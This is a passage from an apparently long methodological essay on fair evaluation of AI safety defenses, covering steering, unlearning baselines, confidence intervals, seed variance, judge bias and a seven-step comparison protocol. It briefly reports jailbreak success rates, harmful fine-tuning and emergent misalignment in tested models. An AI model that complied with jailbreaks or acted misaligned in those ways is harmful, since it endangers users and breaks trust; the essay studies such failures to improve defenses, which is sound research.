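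Some later steering methods do beat prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt changed them strongly at some words and barely at others. Most steering methods add the same vector everywhere. Theirs replaces an activation vector A with

A + α · ReLU(A·w + b) · z,

where z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and the middle factor, which is never negative, decides how strongly to steer at each token. They train w, b and z so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones.

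Applied at every layer, Heyman and Vandeputte's method scored 1.120 on the 9-billion-parameter model, where prompting scored 1.075. On the smaller model, it scored 0.871 and prompting scored 0.731. The prompting scores come from AxBench, but *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports almost the same score, 1.079, from its own run on the larger model. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested a simpler version of their method that imitates the prompt but adds a constant vector at each layer. It scored 1.053 on the larger model, so most of the gain there came from imitating prompts rather than from varying the strength by token. Varying the strength mattered more on the smaller model, where the constant version scored 0.783.

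The new method uses 72 training examples per concept, while prompting needs none. Prompting also beat it on a test of formatting instructions. With the larger Gemma model, prompting alone followed 85.7% of the instructions, the best steering method followed 71.9%, and the two together followed 93.1%. None of these improvements came from sparse autoencoders, for which researchers are still working out how to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the usual practice of taking the features with the highest statistical scores isn't the best choice.

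### Unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Two common tests are TOFU, which has questions about invented authors that the model must forget, and WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Specialized methods such as RMU change the model's weights. RMU disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text and is meant to preserve them on other text.

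The simplest baselines for unlearning don't change the model's weights. A developer can instruct the model not to discuss a subject, or use a filter to block questions or answers about it. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested both approaches on several popular benchmarks and concluded that they can be highly effective, alone or combined with fine-tuning. Even when nobody plans to use these baselines in practice, the paper recommends them as a sanity check on new methods and metrics.

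A small project in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study of research ideas from people and language models, had less favorable results. Random guessing scores about 25% on WMDP. The last two columns show general knowledge and conversation quality.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 49.5% | 47.5% | 61.3% | 7.99 |
| RMU | 28.3% | 48.3% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 7.19 |
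| Prompting | 40.3% | 26.7% | 36.8% | 41.7% | 1.92 |
| Filtering | 51.4% | 29.7% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 1.93 |

RMU nearly eliminated the biology knowledge but did almost nothing about the cybersecurity knowledge, where prompting and filtering did much better. However, both simple methods ruined ordinary conversation. The filtered model kept most of its general knowledge, so its MT-Bench score of 1.93 was probably caused by the filter blocking harmless conversations or by a fault in the setup. This low score is weak evidence against filters in general, but it shows that simple baselines can also be badly tuned.

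Even a perfect filter wouldn't remove any knowledge from the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter, so a filter can't replace unlearning when the weights are public. The difference matters much less when people can reach the model only through a company's website. In both cases, a filter is useful for testing the benchmark. If it gets a top score, the benchmark measures whether the model gives the forbidden answers, not whether it has forgotten them, so a high score for a specialized method doesn't prove forgetting either.

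Researchers were still using the 2024 baselines in 2026. *ICCU* (2026) compares its method with both a filter and a trained classifier in a setting where requests to forget keep arriving. The filter puts the names of all the authors to be forgotten into one prompt and asks a language model whether each question is about any of them. This filter is hard to beat on TOFU, where a name usually identifies the subject. Hazardous biology has no such list of names, so success on TOFU is weak evidence of how well a filter would do there.

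A filter also can't show whether a specialized training objective is better than an ordinary one. The plain alternative is to minimize

L_retain − λ L_forget,

which keeps the loss low on text the model should remember and raises it on text it should forget. If λ or the number of steps is too large, the model breaks down, and if either is too small, it forgets little. A new objective therefore has to beat this one at its best λ, learning rate and stopping point.

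Unlearning research has a better control than backdoor research in one respect. As Xu and colleagues point out, unlearning researchers already compare the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. But they still measure lost ability against the model before unlearning. They could find out how much ability the procedure itself destroys by running it on the model that never saw the data, just as the twin is put through a backdoor defense.

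### Errors in common

Badly chosen training settings distorted comparisons between methods in adversarial training and backdoor removal, and may also have distorted the comparison with LoRA in AxBench. Xu and colleagues present their work as following earlier audits across machine learning, in which a new method's lead disappeared once competing methods had equally good settings.

Using baseline scores from other papers also made gains look larger. The TRADES model, whose training was stopped early, looked much better than published results for plain adversarial training, and the improvement in the autoencoder results looked larger against AxBench's scores than against a rerun. In steering and unlearning, the most useful baseline to add was a prompt or a filter, which needs no training.

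Other errors depended on the field. In backdoor removal, the misleading reference was the defense's own starting model rather than a rival method, so the error changed the reported drawbacks but hardly affected the rankings. In autoencoder steering, unusually, a low score can come from a bad label on a good feature. Unlearning is the only field where the simple baseline can get a perfect score while leaving all of the dangerous knowledge in the model.

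## What should a fair comparison report?

A fair comparison has to account for chance before attributing a gain to the defense. Suppose an undefended model answers 9 of 100 harmful requests and a defended one answers 5. That is a drop of almost half, but it could be due to the small sample of requests or the random seeds used to train the models.

### How large must a difference be?

Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. The textbook interval for a rate p measured on n prompts is

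p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this interval is too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Its width also falls to zero when a model gives no harmful answers. They recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids both problems. *Membrane* (2026) reports no harmful answers to 320 prompts and points out that, by the Wilson interval, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

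The table uses Wilson intervals for the two rates. It calculates the standard error of the gap between them as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, following *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024).

| Prompts | Undefended | Defended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% (4.8% to 16.2%) | 5% (2.2% to 11.2%) | 4 (−3.1 to 11.1) |
| 1,000 | 9% (7.4% to 10.9%) | 5% (3.8% to 6.5%) | 4 (1.8 to 6.2) |

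With 100 prompts, the defense's effect could be anywhere from a three-point increase in harm to an eleven-point decrease. With 1,000, the defense has almost certainly lowered harm for this pair of models. A researcher needs about 630 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

Both models normally answer the same prompts, and Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt, which removes some of the noise. In the smaller test, the best case for the defense is that all five of the defended model's harmful answers come on prompts where the undefended model also failed. The models then differ on four prompts, all in the defense's favor. This is still weak evidence, because chance alone would make all four differences favor the same model one time in eight.

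Models' answers are also partly random. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested the same models five times each on 100 attack prompts, and the safety rate varied with a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points, more than the gap in the example. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this variation. Miller calculates that if prompts range evenly from easy to hard, a second answer to each one cuts the score's variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

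Repeated answers to the same question don't count as extra prompts. Rao and colleagues measured emergent misalignment with eight questions and 50 answers to each. If answers to the same question have a correlation of only 0.1, those 400 answers carry about as much information as 68 independent ones (400 / (1 + 49 × 0.1)).

### Why more prompts don't replace more seeds

These intervals describe two particular trained models. A claim about a defense concerns all the models that the same recipe could produce. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true harmful-response rate from one training seed to another, S the number of seeds per method, and p₁ and p₂ the two rates. The standard error of the gap is then roughly

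√( 2τ²/S + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n ).

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. The table applies the formula to rates of 9% and 5%, with an invented τ of 3 points for both methods.

| Prompts | Seeds per method | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 points |

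A gap of 4 points needs a standard error of about 2 or less. With one seed, no number of prompts gets there.

Measurements on real models show the same limit. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests and collected 20 answers from each to more than 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Even with over 64,000 answers per model, the seed of the safety training, which changed only the order of the examples, accounted for 19% of the variance in how often models complied. The base model accounted for another 32% and its original training data for 49%. (The 19% is itself uncertain, with an interval from 11% to 37%.)

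They also found that the most effective attack stayed the same in 67% of model pairs with different safety-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the original training. A defense tested on a single base model may therefore succeed partly because of that model's particular weak spots. Testing more fine-tuning seeds wouldn't reveal this, so a general claim needs tests on more than one base model.

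Results vary far more between seeds for some methods than for others. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data that was half harmful, using three seeds. The undefended model's harmful-response rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With the Antidote defense, the rate averaged 49.8% and had a standard deviation of 20.1 points, about 40 times as large, so the undefended model's variation would have been a poor estimate of Antidote's.

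Many tables print a rate followed by "±" and the standard deviation over seeds, which, as *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) notes, isn't a confidence interval. With three seeds, the 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations each way, so "63.7 ± 4.7" gives an interval of roughly 52% to 75%. Some large studies use a single seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one training run each. It warns that its intervals leave out the variation between runs.

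### Small choices that move the score

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a safety score varies when nothing important has changed. They used LoRA to fine-tune two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and on an equal number of Alpaca examples. They trained each combination of model and dataset for five epochs with five seeds and tested it with 440 harmful requests.

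Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, after four epochs on Dolly, Llama answered 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. If the 82% model had been the undefended one and the 73% model had received a useless defense, the defense would have appeared to reduce harmful answers by nine percentage points.

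The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, had a smaller effect. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who ran only one seed could have found the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear difference. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because the result then applies to a setting that users may never see.

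When Fraser and colleagues also replaced the answers in the training data with Llama's own answers to the same questions, most of the safety loss disappeared. Quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and LoRA were the same in both cases, so the text of the answers must have caused most of the damage. If a defense adds safety examples that the model wrote and its data-matched baseline adds examples that people wrote, authorship could explain a difference between their results.

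In experiments by Rao and colleagues, quick and lasting recovery from misalignment depended on longer answers in the good data. They saw similar trends with medical advice after controlling for length. So datasets meant to differ only in whether the advice is good should match in length, format and source.

Small choices in testing can also change the result. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated jailbreak attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several reasonable setups, which differed in details such as numerical precision and the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time with a system prompt and 47% of the time without one. They add that most safety datasets have only 100 to 500 prompts, and that a model that fails on 75 of 150 prompts could have a true failure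 rate anywhere from 42% to 58%.

They then compared two widely used judge models on more than five million answers. The judges' disagreement varied by up to 25% with the attack and by up to 24% with the tested model, even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. Such errors can create a false gain because a defense may change how a model writes. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judge models which of two answers was safer, and found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. A defense that teaches a model to apologize more could benefit from this bias. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

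A judge can also count nonsense as harm, as Llama Guard did with single-letter answers. Tests of emergent misalignment often make the opposite error. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent, so a model can look safer because more of its answers are incoherent. If 40 of 100 answers are incoherent and 12 of the other 60 are misaligned, a fair report gives the misalignment rate both as 12% of all answers and as 20% of the coherent ones.

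### A protocol in seven steps

Parts of this protocol are already established practice or published advice. The rest follows from the evidence on missing baselines.

1. Fix the claim and the threat before training. Write down the model, the task, who controls the training and for how long, and the smallest reduction in harm that would matter. If the claim is that a defense costs no task performance, set the largest loss that would still count as none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) proposes fixing such bounds in advance. It also runs a null test on two samples of the same model, where any difference must be an error. Comparing two groups of undefended seeds would serve the same purpose here.

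2. Trace the undefended trade-off curve. Start with the untouched model, which is the zero dose. Then train at several learning rates and save checkpoints, most of them early in training. The learning rate should stay constant within a run, so that each checkpoint is equivalent to a shorter run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tests undefended checkpoints in this way, but making the whole curve the required baseline is a step beyond published practice. The shape of the learning-rate schedule can probably stay out of the search, since Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from changing it.

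3. Give every method the same search budget. If the new defense gets ten settings, so do its rivals and the undefended model, and the paper prints all the results. Beyer and colleagues propose a version of this rule for attacks, which they would compare at equal effort or equal success. Extending it to plain fine-tuning follows from how much safety better settings preserved in the experiments by Kim, Kwak and colleagues.

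4. Add the controls that fit the method. A filter needs random deletion of the same number of examples, with similar lengths. A defense with extra safety data needs an equal amount of ordinary safety data, and one with extra passes through the model needs a simpler run with the same computation available. Several filter papers already include random deletion. The length-matched and compute-matched versions are rare, and the case for them rests on the evidence.

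5. Choose settings and checkpoints on separate data. Beyer and colleagues propose that every safety dataset include a small development set for this purpose, with the full set reserved for the main claims. The task data need a similar split.

6. Continue training to two or three times the planned length. Researchers who study attacks on published weights already do something similar. For defenses meant for ordinary customers, the reason is BLOCK-EM, which worked for one epoch and weakened in the second.

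7. Report every seed, the share of coherent answers, and the verdicts of at least two judges. This is published advice. Fraser and colleagues ask for repeated runs whenever a paper calls one method safer than another, and Beyer and colleagues ask for several judges and a check of about 100 answers by hand. The hand check should cover defended and undefended models, without showing the reader which is which.

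### How many runs does this take?

The estimate below is for one model, one task and one new defense. The small version compares the new defense only with plain fine-tuning, tries three settings of each and uses three seeds. The full version also includes two rival defenses, tries ten settings per method and repeats the chosen settings with five new seeds.

| Training runs | Full version | Small laboratory |
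|---|---|---|
| Search, undefended model | 10 | 3 |
| Search, new defense | 10 | 3 |
| Search, two rivals | 20 | 0 |
| Final runs of each method | 20 | 6 |
| Controls | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 75 | 15 |

A full comparison includes up to three controls, although most defenses need only one or two. A small lab should pick the control that most directly tests its claim, such as random deletion for a filter. Testing earlier stopping points requires no extra training runs, because they come from saved checkpoints.

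Ham and colleagues report that an undefended run on 1,000 examples took just under four minutes on one A100 processor. If the defenses trained as fast as plain fine-tuning, the full version's 75 runs, each three times that long, would take about 15 hours, and 15 runs at double length would take about two hours. Testing may take more compute than training. The full version produces about 145,000 answers to judge, from 100 development prompts at ten checkpoints of every search run and 1,000 test prompts at three checkpoints of every final run.

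With the same hypothetical seed variation of 3 points, the full version could detect gaps of about 5 points at harm rates near 7%. The small version, with 500 prompts, could detect gaps of about 8 points. Smaller gains would have to be reported as unclear. The small version could still show that an early checkpoint matches a defense with a reported gain of 20 or 30 points.

Small laboratories can also get more from each run by varying several sources of chance at once, such as the sample of training data and the starting values, instead of only one. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues recommend this in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). In their experiments, it came closer to an ideal comparison than varying one source did, and it used 1/51 of the computation the ideal required. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates paired intervals and intervals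 for repeated answers.

### What existing tools and papers already do

SafeTuneBed, a toolkit by Hossain and colleagues, solves the problem of incompatible datasets by letting researchers run every method on the same data. It puts seven fine-tuning tasks, their harmful variants, several defenses and several safety tests behind one interface. In its demonstration, when 30% of the data were harmful, Lisa left a model trained on Alpaca with an 18.6% attack success rate, compared with 38.5% for plain LoRA. On clean data, however, Lisa's rate reached 39% on some tasks, while plain LoRA and Vaccine stayed between 12% and 25%.

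The demonstration has no baseline that trains less. It runs plain LoRA with only one amount of training per task, and that amount is large. For GSM8K, it is 50 epochs on 5,000 examples in batches of 5, or 50,000 steps. The toolkit also stores default settings for each method instead of searching equally hard for good settings for every method. The demonstration measures usefulness with MMLU and MT-Bench, not with the tasks the models trained on, so its results can't place a defense on a trade-off curve. Each experiment is a short configuration, so adding runs with less training and a task score should be easy.

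Ham and colleagues come closer to an equal search. Their defense attaches a removable module that makes the model harmful during fine-tuning, so the model learns little from the harmful examples, and then replaces it with a module that strengthens refusals. They publish a search of 24 settings across six rival defenses but don't list any search for plain fine-tuning. The scores of the chosen rival settings reappear in the main results, so they used the same test data to choose the settings and to report the results, which slightly favors the rivals.

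The paper varies the amount of training data, which is the closest it comes to testing less training. With 500 examples instead of 2,500, the undefended model's harmful-response rate fell from 80.0% to 61.8%, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.4% to 67.2%. None of these undefended runs comes near the defended model, which was trained on 1,000 examples and had a harmful-response rate of 8.4% and an accuracy of 77.5%.

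The main tables leave out the model's scores before fine-tuning, which could matter. With three defenses that limit or undo weight changes, the model scored 73% to 75% on GSM8K, compared with 68.4% after plain fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning was making the model worse at math. If so, the best result without a defense might come from not fine-tuning at all.

Entesari and Fazlyab do include the untouched model in *Beyond Average Safety* (2026). Their method limits the share of safety examples on which the model may get noticeably worse. They trained for 20 epochs, or 2,000 steps, with three seeds, and tested harm with 700 prompts. Before fine-tuning, they put each model through an extra alignment stage on 5,000 safe answers. Here are the results for Qwen-3.5-9B when half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the harmful-response rate.

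| Task | Untouched model | Undefended | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.5%, 43.4% | 98.0%, 67.0% | 95.7%, 53.9% |
| News topics | 98.0%, 43.4% | 90.3%, 67.2% | 90.2%, 53.6% |
| GSM8K | 38.0%, 43.4% | 30.0%, 68.1% | 32.5%, 54.8% |

In five of the nine combinations of model and task, a customer would have been better off without any further training, because the original model was both safer and more accurate than the defended one. This was true of Qwen on all three tasks and of Llama-3.1-8B on the two classification tasks. Much of the harm came from the extra alignment stage, which raised Qwen's harmful-response rate from 43.4% to 54.6% before any fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab compare their method with that aligned model, and the method does keep harm close to the aligned model's level.

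Each accuracy figure comes from only 200 test questions, and the GSM8K difference is within the noise. In the classification tasks, an answer counts as correct if it contains the right label, so an untouched model that writes long answers could get credit for mentioning several labels. This scoring problem doesn't affect the harm figures.

The undefended baseline, plain fine-tuning, has no checkpoints between zero and 2,000 steps and no search over learning rates. The researchers searched over settings for their own method but, where they could, copied the settings for competing methods from the original papers. Intermediate checkpoints would be most informative for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, where plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 17% after the alignment stage to 63%, and harm from 35% to 64%. The new method reached 27% accuracy with 36% harm. An undefended checkpoint partway through might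 match that, and saving one would have required no extra training.

### Objections

The undefended baseline usually takes less compute than any other part of the experiment. In Ham and colleagues' measurements, one run of AsFT took 203 minutes, enough time for about 50 undefended runs. Compute is still the most obvious objection to stricter standards. Beyer and colleagues concede that some attacks need hundreds of thousands of passes through the model for each prompt, and that stricter standards could shut out small academic groups. But skipping baselines leaves the work to later researchers. Beyer and colleagues make this argument about papers that use their own small selections of prompts, because everyone else then has to rerun the old methods before comparing anything with them.

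The objection is stronger for large or closed models. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI between $17 and $38 for each run on GPT-4o-mini, so even the small version would cost about $260 to $570. OpenAI's service also kept only the last three checkpoints, too few to trace a curve. Researchers could run the full comparison on a smaller open model and a single pair of runs on the large one, provided they don't present that single pair as proof of a small gain.

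A fair baseline shouldn't receive more safety information than the defense does. Stopping at the safest checkpoint requires harmful test prompts and a way to label the answers, which a company that fine-tunes a model to sort invoices may not have. But most defenses also receive a lot of safety information. Ham and colleagues' method uses 5,000 harmful requests, with both harmful answers and refusals, and Entesari and Fazlyab's uses 5,000 safe answers, compared with a few hundred labeled prompts for choosing a checkpoint.

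When a defense really uses no safety data, the baseline doesn't need any either. The researcher can choose the earliest checkpoint whose task score is within, say, one point of the best, and check its harm score only afterward. This rule won't always find the safest checkpoint, especially where harm rises early and then falls. But any customer who can measure task performance can use it, so a defense that can't beat it offers them little.

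A stronger objection is that strict rules discourage new ideas. Beyer and colleagues themselves list reasons to tolerate noisy tests. Image generation advanced quickly despite flawed measures, and 50 prompts were enough to show that certain attacks succeed almost every time. A new kind of defense may start out worse than a well-tuned baseline but improve later. If reviewers had required every early idea to beat the whole undefended curve, some good ones might never have appeared.

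That is a reason to base the requirements on what a paper claims rather than make them a condition of publication. A paper that explains a new mechanism could report the small version, or even a single run, and state that it hasn't shown an advantage over training less. A paper that urges companies to adopt its method should meet the full standard. Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to reject papers that ignore best practice. Rejection seems too severe for a preliminary study with missing seeds, but reasonable for a headline claim made without comparison to an undefended checkpoint, since the researchers could usually have saved one during a run they were already doing.
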